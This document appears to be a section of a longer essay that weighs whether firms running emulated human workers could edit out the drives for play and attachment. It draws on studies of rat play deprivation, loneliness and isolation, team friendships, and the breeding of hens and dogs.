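Achterberg, Biemans and Vanderschuren (2024), in *Neurexin1α knockout in rats causes aberrant social behaviour*, expected play deprivation to do more damage to rats that were already vulnerable. They used barrier cages for three weeks to deprive normal rats and rats lacking neurexin-1α, a gene linked to autism and schizophrenia, of play. The rats without the gene played more than normal rats, and deprivation did not change how much either kind played later.

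Deprivation did have some effects in adulthood. In a 15-minute meeting, normal rats from barrier cages spent about 180 seconds sniffing and grooming a stranger, while other normal rats spent about 130. But in a different test, deprived rats of both kinds spent slightly less of their time near a stranger. Achterberg and colleagues point out that these encounters were fairly safe, and earlier studies found clearer problems when play-deprived rats met an aggressive animal. St John Wallis and colleagues describe one of those studies, in which the deprived rats suffered more injuries. As with the five-hole task, the damage seems to appear mainly when something goes wrong.

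Rats with little experience of play still seem to enjoy it. Liu, Ilčíková and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal*, gave 53 young male rats an hour of play each weekday under different conditions. Some played under a ceiling too low for them to pin each other (three centimetres at first). Others had a partner from a less playful strain, and the rest played normally. When the researchers tickled them, all three groups chirped about equally often. Because the experiment restricted play without preventing it, a little play may be enough to develop this response, or the response may not depend on play at all. Either way, the accountant could probably still enjoy games if she had been deprived of most of them when young.

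### Benefits that might not last

Weak results like these do little to weaken the editor's argument. If play contributes a great deal to a young brain, the accountant already has the benefit, and if it contributes little, she has less to lose. According to *Early-age social play influences rat cognition* (2026), researchers don't yet understand why rats with similar opportunities to play differ so much as adults, but the firm is scanning one particular adult and can test how flexible she is.

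Research on brain development also partly supports the editor. *The role of sensory experience in the maturation of prefrontal cortical circuits* (Anqueira-González and Canetta, 2026) describes mouse experiments in which changing activity in the prefrontal cortex between about two and five weeks of age had lasting effects on adult thinking. Temporarily silencing one type of prefrontal cell in adult mice had no lasting effect. If play works mainly during a sensitive period like this, the accountant can't get the same effects by playing cards at 40.

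But the adult prefrontal cortex still changes with experience. Anqueira-González and Canetta cite studies in which adult animals that were moved to more stimulating surroundings grew more connections between prefrontal neurons and did better on tasks that depend on this region. *Plasticity in the prefrontal cortex of adult rats* describes rats that got a different cage partner every 48 hours. Their neurons grew longer branches in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, but hardly at all in the medial prefrontal cortex. Neither finding is about play specifically, but they suggest that an adult's flexibility may need some upkeep.

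The deprivation experiments can't settle whether play provides that upkeep. In the experiments by Baarendse, Marquardt and Achterberg, the comparison rats played when they were young and then lived with companions until the tests, so they could keep playing as adults. Their good results don't show what would happen to a rat that played when young and then stopped. An experiment closer to the accountant's situation would let young rats play normally, prevent them from playing as adults, and give them a reversal test some months later. It would be closer still if the researchers also suppressed the adults' drive to play, because a rat that still wants to play may do badly out of frustration.

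### What adults might get from play

Adult rats still play. In the experiment by Achterberg and colleagues, after a day alone, normal 11-week-old rats pounced on a stranger's neck about 13 times in 15 minutes in pairs of males and 23 times in pairs of females. Ham and Pellis (2024), in *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats*, write that adult rats use play to assess and manage their relationships, especially who dominates whom, and that other mammals may do the same. St John Wallis and colleagues add that social play may relieve tension between adults.

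An emulated accountant might have less use for social play, because her employer can decide who is in charge, and a copy that works alone for an hour has no relationships to manage. In a team that works together for years, teasing and lunchtime games might prevent quarrels that would cost the firm more than the games do. But the animal studies don't show how many quarrels play prevents, or whether politeness alone would prevent as many.

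Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed a more general benefit of play in 2001, which they called "training for the unexpected". They argued that playing animals deliberately put themselves in awkward positions. For example, a rat rolls onto its back and lets its partner stand over it, or a running animal twists until it nearly falls. Because the risk is low, the animal can practise recovering from a loss of balance or control, and it may then panic less when the same thing happens outside play.

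Young rats do seem to look for this kind of play. Ham and Pellis (2025), in *Groups of familiar male rats form unstable partner preferences when play fighting*, watched eight groups of six young males. When a rat attacked one of its favourite partners and the partner defended itself, the two swapped roles about 47 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for partners it avoided. A rat that wanted only to win would presumably choose partners that never reversed the roles. This shows what rats like, and other research suggests that taking turns helps them develop social skills. However, Ham and Pellis did not test whether it made these rats better at handling surprises.

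Nothing in the theory limits the benefit of play to childhood. An adult who faces new kinds of trouble could gain from new kinds of play, as the programmer did when her snowflake-shaped invoices led to a real repair. An employer could try to get the same benefit from training, by giving one accountant a week of invented emergencies, such as forged receipts or a corrupted ledger, and then copying her. This might work well for emergencies that someone at the firm can think of, but nobody would have thought to put snowflake-shaped invoices in a training course.

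St John Wallis and colleagues also discuss a theory that positive emotions make people consider a wider range of actions. In experiments, people in a good mood thought of more things they might do, and their visual attention widened. Horses in a positive emotional state were quicker to stop responding to a signal that no longer brought a reward. If play has this effect, it would work at any age, but the effect would wear off, so adults would need to keep playing even if they had played as children. But the theory covers positive emotions from any source, so music or a good meal might work as well, and Bostrom expects the owners of emulations to set their workers' moods directly.

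### Playful people

Much of the evidence on human adults comes from questionnaires. St John Wallis and colleagues cite studies in which people who rated themselves as more playful also rated themselves as more adaptable, less stressed and better at coping, including during the COVID-19 pandemic. A study of older women found that those who became more playful also became more resilient by their own account. These are all correlations between answers from the same people. Someone with a cheerful view of herself may rate herself highly on both playfulness and coping, and a person whose life is going well may have more energy for play.

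Experiments can test whether play is the cause. In one randomised trial with a placebo group, René Proyer and others gave adults online exercises to make them more playful. The exercises increased playfulness, improved wellbeing and reduced depression. This is better evidence that playfulness can help adults, but it doesn't show that playfulness improves their work. The trial also tested the effect of adding playfulness, and the harm from removing a normal amount could be larger or smaller than the benefit from adding more.

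In several trials, researchers measured children's flexibility directly by asking them to sort cards by one rule and then by another. Programmes of pretend play and role play lasting seven or eight weeks improved the children's sorting, but two others, lasting five and six weeks, had no effect. In the successful trials, the researchers tested the children at the end of each programme, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasted.

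One of the trials that did find an improvement used a single nine-minute session of physical play with children aged about two and a half. That is hardly long enough to restructure the prefrontal cortex, so the session more likely changed the children's mood or alertness. Play might do the same for an adult. An employer could give every copy of an emulated accountant this benefit with a single card game, by starting each copy from the accountant's state just after the game.

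Adults also play when they are bored at work, according to a 2007 study of workplace boredom that St John Wallis and colleagues cite. The boredom probably comes first, so an employer who saw play as slack and edited out the wish to play would still have a bored worker. An accountant who used to make a game of the invoices might stare at them instead. To get the time back, the employer would also have to make her less easily bored, and boredom may be part of what drives her to find a quicker method.

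Playfulness has disadvantages for an employer too. One common questionnaire includes being uninhibited as part of it, and some researchers associate it with poor restraint and a taste for risk, which few firms would want in an auditor. More play doesn't always lead to a better adult, either. In one study, mice that played more when young were more anxious and explored less later. An editor might therefore be able to reduce the drive to play in some people without harming their work, even if deleting it completely would be a mistake.

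### An hour of invoices and ten years of research

Suppose a copy of the accountant checks ten invoices in an hour, and then the firm deletes her. She doesn't need play to develop skills for later, because she won't exist to use them. An hour is probably too short for the flexibility she gained in childhood to fade. She starts rested and has little time to get bored, and if a good mood helps her work, the firm can copy her just after a game. Even the rats that Baarendse and colleagues isolated did as well as other rats at a familiar task, and the accountant had a normal childhood.

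One of the ten invoices might be a kind of fraud she has never seen. She would then need flexibility, but she would still have what she brought from the scan, as long as the edit left alone the circuits that produce it. The editor's argument is therefore strong for this job. The saving is small, so even a tiny loss of speed would cancel it out, but the firm could test whether the edit is worth making by running thousands of edited and unedited copies on the same invoices and counting the mistakes.

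Suppose a drug company employs an emulated chemist for ten years to find out why a vaccine spoils in hot weather. She will probably spend months on wrong explanations, and will have to give them up when the results contradict them, much as a rat has to give up a choice that no longer brings food. Her instruments will change, and she will work with some of the same colleagues throughout. If adult play maintains flexibility, prepares people for surprises, relieves boredom or keeps colleagues on good terms, she could lose those benefits over ten years without it.

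The evidence that she would lose them is indirect. It consists mainly of effects on young rats, a plausible theory, signs that the adult brain keeps changing, and human studies that seldom measure work. The editor could also leave her curiosity intact, which might be enough. St John Wallis and colleagues mention a recent proposal that play evolved as a by-product of exploring out of curiosity, and that both help animals adapt to change. A chemist who still wanted to know why the vaccine spoiled might try odd experiments without finding them fun. But if play and curiosity are so closely related, an editor may find it hard to remove one without weakening the other.

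The editor's argument is weaker for the chemist than for the copy handling invoices, because it assumes that a drive has no further use once it has served one purpose. Being wrong about that would matter very little if the worker exists for an hour and does familiar work. Over ten years of unfamiliar work, play could become useful in several ways, and the editor would need evidence against each of them.

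A firm would also find it much harder to test the edit on her. Running her simulation faster would shorten the wait, but the firm would still have to pay for ten subjective years of computing for each chemist in the trial. It would probably be tempted to use a shorter test on familiar problems, where an edited chemist might do as well as an unedited one and waste less time. The isolated rats passed that kind of test and showed their impulsiveness only when the researchers changed the timing. Firms that chose edits by short, routine trials would therefore tend to remove play even from workers who needed it.

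A firm that employs both kinds of worker doesn't have to edit them the same way. It could leave play intact in the long-lived accountant who deals with clients and learns their habits, and remove it only from the copies she supplies for an hour's work. If the chemist became stubborn after the edit, the firm could restore her drive to play, but reverting to a version saved before the edit would lose everything she had learned from her experiments since.

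## Whether a trained adult still needs attachment

People play much less once they grow up, but they go on forming attachments to partners, friends and children all their lives. An employer could still make the same argument about attachment as about play, that the accountant's early bonds helped to form her mind, every copy inherits the result, and the drive is no longer needed. But if attachment only helped a young brain to develop, we might expect it to fade as play does. It could persist because it helps adults raise children, which is of no use to a firm, or because it does something for adults that would also affect their work.

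### Monkeys and children without a carer

In the 1950s the psychologist Harry Harlow took infant rhesus monkeys from their mothers the day after birth and gave each one two dummies. One was bare wire and supplied food. The other was covered in cloth and supplied none, yet the infants spent far more time clinging to it, according to *Adult Health and Early Life Adversity*. Many researchers had assumed that infants needed their mothers only for food.

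Harlow's group later kept infant monkeys in total isolation, which *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* defines as being unable to see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. The group reported in 1965 that monkeys isolated for their first three months largely recovered, while those isolated for six months or a year had severe and lasting trouble with other monkeys.

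The best evidence on children comes from Bucharest. Researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 30 months from all six of the city's institutions for young children and randomly assigned 68 of them to high-quality foster care (*Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents*). In 2022, Humphreys, King and colleagues reported that, at 18, those assigned to foster care scored nine IQ points higher on average than those assigned to usual care, a difference of 0.6 standard deviations.

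Foster parents also talk to a child, play with her and notice when she is ill, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from attachment. The accountant's copies also keep whatever intelligence her childhood gave her. *Development of the rodent prefrontal cortex* (Chen, Kim and Kawaguchi, 2025) describes further evidence from mice that disrupting an input to the prefrontal cortex does more harm in youth than in adulthood. None of these experiments took the capacity for attachment away from an adult who had grown up with it.

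### A day without company

In *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger*, Tomova and colleagues (2020) had 40 sociable adults spend ten hours alone, without email, social media or fiction. On another day they fasted for ten hours, and on a third they lived as usual. After each day they looked at pictures of flowers and of their favourite foods and social activities while in a brain scanner.

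Thirty-six of the 40 felt lonelier after their day alone. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated their craving for company at 66 on average, compared with 80 for food after the fast. The brain results are less clear than the paper's title suggests. The team located the relevant part of the midbrain in two ways, by its anatomy and by finding the spots that responded most to novelty and reward in each person. Pictures of company set off a stronger response after isolation than after fasting in those spots, but not in the anatomical region. Neither method showed a reliably stronger response to these pictures after isolation than on the ordinary day. The response to food was weaker after isolation than on the ordinary day, so being alone may have narrowed what people wanted.

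In *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, Tomova, Towner and colleagues (2025) studied people aged 16 to 19. After three or four hours alone, the participants felt lonelier and less cheerful, but they decided faster to pursue rewards and learned more efficiently which choices were rewarded, according to *The developing adolescent brain*. This is closer to the opposite of what we would expect if the narrowing described above extended to other rewards, in which case a lonely accountant might care less about a bonus. If adults react as these participants did, a firm that runs copies for an afternoon might gain a little from keeping them alone.

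A longer day without company might be tiring. Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, compared eight hours alone with eight hours that included four half-hour calls to friends and family. Without the calls, the 30 participants, all women, felt more tired and rated their energy 1.7 points lower on a scale from 4 to 20. Going without food for eight hours had about the same effect. The team also followed 87 adults during a Covid-19 lockdown. Those who lived alone or were very sociable had less energy on days without company.

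The calls took up two of the eight hours. The researchers didn't measure how much work the women could do, but the accountant would have to work a third faster in the remaining six hours to get the same amount done. An employer looking only at one day's output would probably cancel most of the calls.

### Years without company

*Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* (Nakou, Dragioti and colleagues, 2025) combined 86 studies of older adults. Death rates were 35 per cent higher among socially isolated people, who have few contacts, and 14 per cent higher among lonely people, who feel they have too few. *Loneliness without an epidemic* summarises an analysis of 90 studies and 2.2 million people that gave nearly the same figures, 32 and 14 per cent.

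Loneliness seems to matter more than isolation for the mind. Yoneda, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Is My Loneliness Killing Me?*, ran identical analyses on 11 long-term studies with 175,070 participants. Each extra point of loneliness on a ten-point scale went with a 9 per cent higher rate of severe cognitive impairment, compared with 3 per cent for each point of isolation. If these percentages compound, five extra points of loneliness go with a rate about 54 per cent higher, compared with about 16 per cent for five extra points of isolation.

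The links with everyday thinking are much weaker. In *Loneliness and cognition in older adults*, Lee, Sutin and colleagues (2025) tested memory, attention, numerical reasoning and other abilities in more than 20,000 people from seven countries. The correlation between loneliness and overall performance was −0.10, and it shrank to −0.04 after they adjusted for symptoms of depression. Loneliness may harm thinking by causing depression, or depression may cause both loneliness and poorer thinking. *Social isolation and cognitive decline in older adults*, which covers 24 countries, gives a similarly small figure for isolation, −0.07. Nobody would notice a difference this small in a single accountant, though a firm with thousands of copies might. However, these results may not apply to emulations, because nearly all of the participants were old and an emulation need not age.

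Enforced isolation has larger effects. According to *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments*, almost every study of people confined against their will for ten days or more has found psychological harm, with early signs that include restlessness, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. However, prisoners in isolation lose much more than company. *Short-term isolation effects on the brain, cognitive performance, and sleep* reports that most research on isolated and confined groups such as astronauts found worse problem-solving, memory or attention, but some found no change over periods of up to 520 days.

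Isolation can also change how cautious an animal is. In *Social housing status impacts rhesus monkeys' affective responding*, adult monkeys housed alone took food from beside a threatening object more quickly than those housed with companions. An auditor changed in this way might stand up to an angry client more easily, but she might also ignore a warning sign in the accounts.

### Which of these harms need a body

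Many of the harms of loneliness pass through organs that an emulation may not have. *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* (Mavrych, Mansour et al., 2025) describes two main routes. The adrenal glands release more of the stress hormone cortisol, and immune cells produce more inflammatory substances, which contribute to heart disease. An emulated accountant has no arteries to damage, and the firm could hold her simulated cortisol at a healthy level. Doing so would also affect her brain, because cortisol acts on the hippocampus and hypothalamus.

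An emulation would be more likely to share the effects on mood. *Investigating relationships between loneliness, social isolation and health* (Hilliard, Wootton and colleagues, 2026) used three methods to test whether loneliness and isolation harm health. The researchers looked for associations in a large British health database, compared siblings, who share a family background, and used genetic variants that make loneliness or isolation more likely. Illness can't change the genes a person was born with, so the genetic method helps rule out poor health as the cause of the loneliness. The results supported an effect of both loneliness and isolation on mental health and wellbeing. They didn't support an effect on heart disease, stroke or diabetes, though the researchers couldn't exclude one.

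Isolation may also predict death for practical reasons. A man who lives alone and has a stroke may have nobody there to call an ambulance. The accountant's hardware needs maintenance, but no friend has to notice when something is wrong with it.

All of this evidence concerns deprivation in people who could still form attachments, and the lonely ones wanted more company than they had. If the harm comes mainly from wanting company, an edit that removed the want might prevent it. Mavrych and colleagues cite research in which inflammatory gene activity rose with loneliness but, once the researchers controlled for loneliness, was not reliably linked to the number of people someone knew. Some religious recluses also say solitude does them good, but they chose it and may feel attached to God or to their order, so we can't learn much from them about someone who can't feel attached to anyone.

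An employer could reasonably conclude that keeping the accountant lonely for years is a bad idea. The same evidence also gives the employer some reason to delete her need for her sister rather than leave it unmet.

### Feelings that make a promise credible

Even if an edited accountant stayed healthy and alert, other people might find her harder to trust. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions help people solve commitment problems, in which they would do better if they could bind themselves now to act against their own interest later. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

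1. Two accountants could earn more by setting up a practice together, but each would have chances to steal from the other without getting caught.
2. If both care only about money, each expects the other to steal, so they never open the practice.
3. A woman who would feel terrible about robbing her partner won't do it, even when it is safe.
4. If the other accountant can tell that she is like this, they can go into business, and both end up richer.
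5. Thieves would like to seem honest too, so the signs have to be hard to fake, such as a blush or a long record of fair dealing.

Frank applied the same idea to love. A husband who stays only because he has found nobody better will leave when somebody better comes along, and his wife would be unwise to give up her career for him. If he is attached to her, leaving would hurt him, so she can rely on him more.

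Some of this would survive the removal of attachment. Guilt and sympathy also keep people honest with strangers, so an accountant who felt nothing for her sister might still be ashamed to steal from a client. Frank's argument also matters less to a firm that can test its copies by offering them bribes than to long-lived emulations who deal with partners from other firms.

### Keeping score with feelings

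Sadedin, Duéñez-Guzmán and Leibo (2023) simulated a related idea in *Emotions and courtship help bonded pairs cooperate*. They put 500 simple agents into pairs that repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating scores best in any single round. Two cooperators got 3 points each. If only one agent cheated, it got 5 points and the other lost 1. If both cheated, they got nothing. The agents sometimes mistook cooperation for cheating, or the reverse. Those that scored well had more offspring, which inherited their emotional reactions with small mutations.

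An agent's attachment to its partner was a number between −1 and 1, which each exchange moved up or down. Above 0.5 the agent always stayed, below −0.5 it always left, and in between, its chance of staying was the number plus 0.5. Sadedin and colleagues call this emotional bookkeeping. The agent doesn't need to remember what its partner did, because its feeling toward the partner summarizes their past exchanges.

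Suppose an agent's attachment starts at 0, rises by 0.2 after each good exchange and falls by 0.4 after each apparent betrayal. Five good exchanges bring it to 1. One betrayal then lowers it to 0.6, and the agent still certainly stays, which is sensible because the betrayal may have been a misunderstanding. A second betrayal lowers attachment to 0.2 and the chance of staying to 70 per cent, and a third lowers the chance to 30 per cent. In the version without bookkeeping, only the latest exchange counts, so the agent would have a 30 per cent chance of staying after the first apparent betrayal, however good the partnership had been.

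Bookkeeping also exposes a partner who occasionally cheats and hopes to pass it off as a mistake. With these numbers, attachment rises over time only if the partner seems to cooperate in more than two-thirds of exchanges. In the simulation, agents with emotional bookkeeping cooperated more than agents without it when there were misunderstandings. They did better still if they could first court, by trying each other out in exchanges that earned no points. Sadedin and colleagues count small talk and social play as such courtship, so an editor who removed play might also remove one way coworkers learn whom to trust.

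The researchers then let cheats give up some of their payoff to look like cooperators. When this disguise took little or nothing from their payoff, cooperation collapsed under most conditions, and emotional bookkeeping often made the collapse worse. Cooperation recovered only when the disguise reduced the cheats' payoff greatly and the agents had both courtship and bookkeeping. An accountant who keeps her attachments may be similarly exposed, since a fraudster who could imitate her sister's voice might persuade her to make a payment she would refuse a stranger.

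The simulated agents differ greatly from office workers. Their attachment affects whether they stay with a partner, but nothing in the simulation corresponds to being comforted or missing someone. They also choose for themselves whether to stay, and they keep what they earn by cheating. A firm can assign partners and reward the pair as a whole, so good management could remove some of the temptation that attachment helps people resist.

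### Friends on a team

Hanson's claim that relationships help people work needs evidence about what teams produce, as well as who gets promoted. *Friends With Performance Benefits* (2018), a meta-analysis of 26 studies by Seunghoo Chung and colleagues, compared groups of friends with groups of acquaintances. The friends did better by about 0.31 standard deviations, which would put the average group of friends ahead of about 62 per cent of the groups of acquaintances. The advantage grew with group size. It appeared in tasks where the group had to produce as much as possible, but was not clear in tasks where the group had to find the single best answer.

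How much friendship is worth to an employer depends on how much output varies between teams. If the standard deviation is 10 per cent of average output, friendship adds about 3 per cent, equivalent to roughly 15 minutes' work in an eight-hour day. If it is 30 per cent, friendship is worth about 45 minutes. Many friends would spend longer than that talking over lunch, though some would need the break anyway.

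These studies also compare friends with acquaintances who could have become friends. They don't include anyone unable to form a bond. Friends may also work well together because they know each other's habits and aren't afraid to point out a mistake, and two edited accountants could learn each other's habits without growing fond of each other. The chemist with ten years of research ahead of her has more to gain from real friendships, since she will need colleagues who tell her unwelcome things. But her main task is to find out why a vaccine spoils, which looks more like searching for one right answer than producing as much as possible.

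### Workers who need few people

Some people already keep others at a distance and prefer to rely on themselves, a pattern psychologists call avoidant attachment. In *Standoffish Perhaps, but Successful as Well* (2012), Tsachi Ein-Dor and colleagues found that more avoidant professional singles tennis players tended to rank higher, even after accounting for training. They also found signs of an advantage among computer science students. Both groups do much of their work alone, and a solitary accountant like the one Caplan would hire might do just as well.

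Avoidant people still have the capacity for attachment, and may simply have learned not to depend on it. People with strong psychopathic traits are closer to an edited worker in that their bonds tend to be shallow. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found that these traits were associated with slightly worse job performance and slightly more misconduct. But psychopathic people also tend to be impulsive and to feel little guilt. Either trait could explain the misconduct, and an edit aimed only at attachment might not cause either one.

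Neither group is evidence that weak attachment ruins a career. But employers have chosen these people for jobs that suit them, and a firm that edited every accountant the same way would lose that match.

### Loyal to the wrong people

The feelings that make the accountant a good partner can also work against her employer. Besides grieving for her sister, she might let an error pass to keep a favourite colleague from being fired.

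Attachment could also help workers bargain together. A strike is a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since all the strikers may gain if they hold out, but each can do better by going back to work while the others stay out. People who care about each other are less likely to do that. If one-hour copies strike, the firm can replace them with new ones from a file it saved before the dispute. It would have much more trouble replacing a team of chemists eight years into a project, because their earlier copies don't know what the team has learned since. So the firm has the most reason to fear attachment in long-running teams, whose members are also the most likely to need it.

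An employer might try to keep the useful part of attachment by redirecting it to coworkers. If the accountant felt about her team as she now feels about her sister, she would have a reason to help her colleagues, and family would no longer distract her. But she would grieve when the firm deleted one of them, and a team so devoted to each other could more easily organize a strike.

The firm could direct the accountant's attachment at a supervisor instead. If the supervisor is also an emulation, the firm can keep a saved copy, so she need never die or retire. But having fifty devoted accountants would give her a great deal of power. She could take their side in a dispute or ask them to hide her mistakes. The accountant would also want to talk to her, and being comforted by a supervisor takes up working time just as a call from a sister does.

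Loyalty to the firm itself would avoid these rivalries. But it would be closer to patriotism than to attachment, and nothing in the research on voles or separated infants shows how an editor could produce it. It might also be less useful in daily work, because an accountant who loves the company but doesn't care about the man at the next desk has less reason to stay late and help him finish.

### Contracts, checks and copies

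Firms already get work from people who aren't attached to them by paying bonuses, threatening dismissal and checking results. Checking is easier with an emulation, because the firm can record everything she types and have another worker repeat a sample of her invoices. Repeating one invoice in 20 would add about 5 per cent to the computing bill. With the illustrative figures above, this cost is more than friendship would be worth if teams differ by 10 per cent, and less if they differ by 30 per cent.

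Punishments and rewards work less well on short-lived copies. A copy who will end in an hour has no career to lose and can't spend a bonus. The firm could offer to pay someone who will outlast her, such as her sister or the accountant she was copied from. But paying her sister won't motivate her if she no longer cares about her sister. Paying the accountant works only if she cares what happens to the accountant, which an edit to attachment might also affect. Deleting her attachments could therefore leave the firm with fewer ways to motivate her.

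Teams of identical copies might need less trust. Two accountants who were copied from the same file this morning have the same skills, habits and values, so each can predict fairly well what the other will do. If one is thinking of cheating the other, she has to consider that her colleague is probably thinking the same. But they are also poor at checking each other, because they will often fall for the same tricks and probably be tempted by the same bribes. For audits, at least, a firm has good reason to mix copies of different people, who would have to learn to trust each other.

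A team would have to learn only once whom to believe. The firm could let a mixed team of four work together for a month, spend an hour a day over lunch, and become friends. It could then save all four and start every later team from those files. If it runs 1,000 such teams for a day each, the 20 or so hours of lunch come to about 72 seconds per team, and each team starts the morning already knowing whom to believe. This works only if the firm leaves the friendships in place when it makes the copies. It could try to keep the old bonds and block new ones. The drug experiments in voles suggest that forming a bond and acting on an existing one are partly separate, but nobody has shown that an animal can permanently lose the first ability and keep the second.

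## What animal breeders have removed and kept

No employer has yet edited a worker's drives, but animal breeders have been changing the drives of their stock for thousands of years, often to increase output. A farmer who breeds only from the hens that lay the most eggs doesn't need to know anything about their brains. If a drive gets in the way of laying, it will become rarer in the flock, even if the farmer never notices it. A firm that tried a thousand changes on copies of the accountant, and kept whichever raised output, would be doing much the same thing.

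The firm would have several advantages over breeders, who have to wait a generation to see a result and can't return an animal to an earlier state. Breeders can only select among existing differences, such as those between mouse strains that need more or less company. They also need animals that survive and reproduce, which limits the damage they can do. The firm could delete a circuit that every healthy animal has, and restore a saved copy if the result was bad.

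Selective breeding also replaces a hen with another whose brain develops without the drive, whereas an edit would remove the drive from an emulated accountant who has had it all her life. Breeding is therefore better evidence of which drives a producer would want to remove than of how an adult would fare without them.

### Why a broody hen costs eggs

Broodiness is the drive to sit on eggs until they hatch. A broody hen hardly leaves the nest, turns her eggs, pulls back any that roll away, and clucks and raises her feathers at anyone who comes near. Meanwhile, she stops laying. Her body releases more of the hormone prolactin and less luteinising hormone, and her ovaries shrink (Basheer, Haley and colleagues, 2015, *Genetic loci inherited from hens lacking maternal behaviour*). Incubation takes about three weeks, so a hen that laid 300 eggs a year would miss about 17, and more before she started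 laying again.

For most of the chicken's history, a hen that wouldn't sit on her eggs left no chicks. Basheer and colleagues believe that breeders could not have produced hens without the drive to sit until they had artificial incubation. The Egyptians, and later the Chinese, had mastered it on a large scale at least 3,000 years ago. Wild jungle fowl, the chicken's ancestors, lay 10 to 15 eggs a year, while modern laying hens lay about 300. Better feed and selection for laying explain some of the difference, but a hen that kept stopping to brood could not lay that many.

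### White Leghorns and Silkies

Basheer and colleagues compared White Leghorns, a breed that farmers keep for eggs, with Silkies, an ornamental breed that keepers value for its mothering. They put hard-boiled eggs in the nest boxes and watched the hens until they were a year old. Among the Silkies, 90.5 per cent went broody, while none of the Leghorns did.

When the researchers crossed the two breeds, 97 per cent of the daughters went broody, more than among the Silkies themselves. A hen has to be laying before she can go broody, and the crossbred hens probably laid more, so they had more chances. In the next generation, 46 per cent of 276 hens went fully broody and another 28 per cent showed some signs. One Silkie parent was enough to restore the drive that breeders had eliminated from Leghorns. This doesn't show how much of the underlying circuitry Leghorns still have, because the crossbred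 hens inherited a complete set of Silkie genes.

The team found no single gene that an editor could switch off. A stretch of chromosome 8 accounted for about 12 per cent of the difference between the breeds in early broodiness, and a stretch of chromosome 1 for about 26 per cent of the difference over the whole test, though the evidence for the second was weaker. At several other places in the genome, the Leghorn version seemed to make hens broodier, probably because it made them lay more. Four of the eight places the team identified have links to thyroid hormones, which help birds time their breeding to the length of the day. Breeders may therefore have extended the laying season without much changing the hen's interest in the eggs themselves.

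Poultry breeders removed broodiness without understanding the brain. According to *Ovarian Transcriptome Profile from Egg-Laying Period to Incubation Period*, scientists have studied broodiness for a century, and how it is controlled is still unclear. This counts against Hanson's expectation that poor understanding would limit employers to small tweaks, although the breeders took far longer than a firm would want to.

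The side effects of breeding out broodiness are hard to isolate. Commercial laying hens are prone to weak bones and injurious pecking, and a break from laying would give their bones some chance to recover, but breeders changed much else about these birds. The Wuding chicken of Yunnan, in China, still goes broody, and *Spatiotemporal Expression Inversion of CYP11A1 in the HPO Axis* describes it as resistant to stress and able to live on poor feed. However, it hasn't been intensively bred for any trait, so its hardiness may have nothing to do with broodiness. Sitting on eggs is also a different behaviour from looking after chicks, so a Leghorn that ignores her eggs may still have the system that Panksepp called CARE.

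### Birds that still brood

Turkey breeders have not got as far. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* reports that up to 20 to 30 per cent of breeding hens in modern strains still go broody. Farm workers look for the birds that won't leave the nest, mark them with spray and move them to separate pens. A turkey that wants to sit and can't becomes frustrated. An edit that only partly worked could likewise leave the accountant with a weaker wish to hear from her sister and no way to satisfy it.

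Broodiness is useful where hens raise their own chicks outdoors, though a commercial egg producer would want no broody hens. *An exploratory study on differences in maternal care between two ecotypes* describes a search in Nigeria for hens that would lay well and also protect their chicks from predators. The researchers wanted at least 15 broody hens of each of two local types. In seven months, 10 of 30 hens of one type and 5 of 30 of the other went broody.

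### Dogs that play with people

Adult wolves play much less than adult dogs, and dogs are unusual in how much they play with another species. *The link between selection for function and human-directed play behaviour in dogs* (Kolm, Temrin and colleagues, 2020) is the largest comparison of breeds, and uses records of 89,352 dogs that the Swedish Kennel Club tested between 1997 and 2013. In the test, the dog's owner and a stranger throw a rag to each other and then to the dog, and the stranger offers the dog a tug of war. A dog that shows no interest scores 1, and one that starts very fast and plays very actively scores 5.

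The team grouped 132 breeds by the work their ancestors did, using the American Kennel Club's categories, and allowed for how closely the breeds are related. They also used the breeds' family tree to estimate how playful their common ancestor was.

| Group | Typical work | Estimated play score |
|---|---|---|
| Sporting | Finding and retrieving game | 3.55 |
| Herding | Controlling livestock | 3.34 |
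| Terrier | Hunting vermin, guarding | 3.15 |
| Hound | Hunting in packs | 3.14 |
| Working | Guarding, pulling sleds | 3.10 |
| Common ancestor | | 2.93 |
| Non-sporting | Watchdogs and house dogs | 2.71 |
| Toy | Companionship | 2.49 |

The estimates for the groups are uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. The only clear difference was that sporting and herding dogs played more than non-sporting and toy dogs. An earlier, smaller study found no difference between breed types, which Kolm and colleagues attribute to its size and to its not allowing for ancestry. Training might also explain some of the gap between groups, since all the dogs were over a year old and their owners had volunteered them. But *A Descriptive Methodology for Studying the Ontogeny of Object Play* found that breeds already differ as puppies in how they play with objects in company.

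Sporting and herding dogs work within sight of a handler and have to respond to directions. Kolm and colleagues suggest that breeders favoured playful dogs for this work because play strengthens the bond with the handler and helps with training. They think it less likely that breeders selected for trainability and got playfulness along with it, because playfulness towards people varies fairly independently of other traits in modern breeds. It is also fairly independent of how much a dog plays with other dogs, so breeders could increase one without the other. The toy breeds are harder to explain, since one might expect a companion to be playful. Perhaps their owners mainly wanted a lap dog, or perhaps a tug of war with a stranger is a poor test of playfulness in a very small dog.

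### Paying a worker in play

Handlers commonly reward detection dogs with play. The dog learns that finding the smell of explosives brings a ball or a tug toy, and will search a whole row of luggage for a short game. This works only with a dog that badly wants to play, so trainers look for dogs that will chase a ball again and again. It also works less well when the dog has just played for an hour, so handlers have to ration games. Sheepdogs are a less clear case, because their trainers usually reward them by letting them keep working the sheep.

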